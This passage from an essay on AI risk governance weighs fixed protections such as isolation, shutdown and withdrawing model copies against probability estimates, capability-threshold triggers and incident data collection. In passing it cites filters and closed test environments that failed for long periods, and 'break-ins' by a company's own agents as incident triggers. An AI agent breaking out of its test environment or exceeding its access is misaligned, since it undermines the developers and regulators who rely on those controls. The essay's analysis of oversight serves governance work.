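A floor also gives developers a reason to present judgement as calculation. The evaluation row multiplies three factors, but the first is a guess. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the weakest important input instead of the form of the result. With that condition, it is a good rule for wording because it would stop developers from claiming more than they know, although it could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

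### Require protections whatever the probability

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. Aviation's rule against single failures is one such guarantee. For AI, a regulator could set requirements that can be checked without a likelihood, such as that no single error gives a model under test access to the internet, or that a company can, within an hour, withdraw every copy of a model it hosts.

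Such guarantees are much harder to give for the model itself. An engineer can inspect a second valve, but a frontier model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers have no blueprint of its internal logic. Touzet and colleagues accept this and want more research on AI systems with provable properties. Until that research succeeds, fixed requirements can cover only what surrounds the model, such as isolation, access and shutdown.

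Even there, a written requirement is not enough. Anthropic intended its filters to be on and its test environment to be closed, but for long periods neither was true. Inspectors would have to check that the protections are working, as they do with aircraft. Cost is another objection, because without some idea of probability nobody can say when to stop adding safeguards. That is a reason to keep the list short and reserve it for the worst outcomes, but it seems a weak reason to have no list, since isolating a test environment is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

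### Tie action to observable triggers

Capability thresholds are triggers that a company sets in advance to avoid arguing about probability under the pressure of a launch. A large advantage of thresholds over likelihood ratings is that an outsider can sometimes check whether a model has crossed them.

Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher. Some revisions fix a threshold that measured the wrong thing. Outsiders can't easily tell these from revisions that merely suit the company, particularly when the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and wants to release the model.

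The tests are also getting harder to interpret. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it cannot show when they pass a higher level. Incidents are clearer triggers, such as any break-in by a company's own agents or filter failure that lasts more than a day. But they come after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if the harm is fast and irreversible.

Competition weakens triggers. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. A trigger in law would not have this problem within one country. Triggers look like the most workable basis for decisions at present, provided someone other than the developer judges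 whether they have been met.

### Collect the missing data

The last response is to build up the record, as aviation did. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers and regulators would need to connect information on where companies use the models, what users do with them, and what harm results.

In the example, if police and power companies shared their records and found ten serious attempts a year instead of one, the evaluation estimate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That count would improve the estimate more than any number of further tests of the model.

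Companies have reasons to hold such data back. METR had extensive access to non-public evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry for a company that fears a race, but it means readers have to take the rating on trust. Much of the non-public evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain even with access to it.

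The more basic objection is that regulators would need years to standardise reports and agree on denominators, while companies kept replacing the models that the data describe. Data collection is still worth starting now, because records of attempts, filter failures and agents' break-ins will remain useful for the next generation of models even where records of a particular model's mistakes do not.
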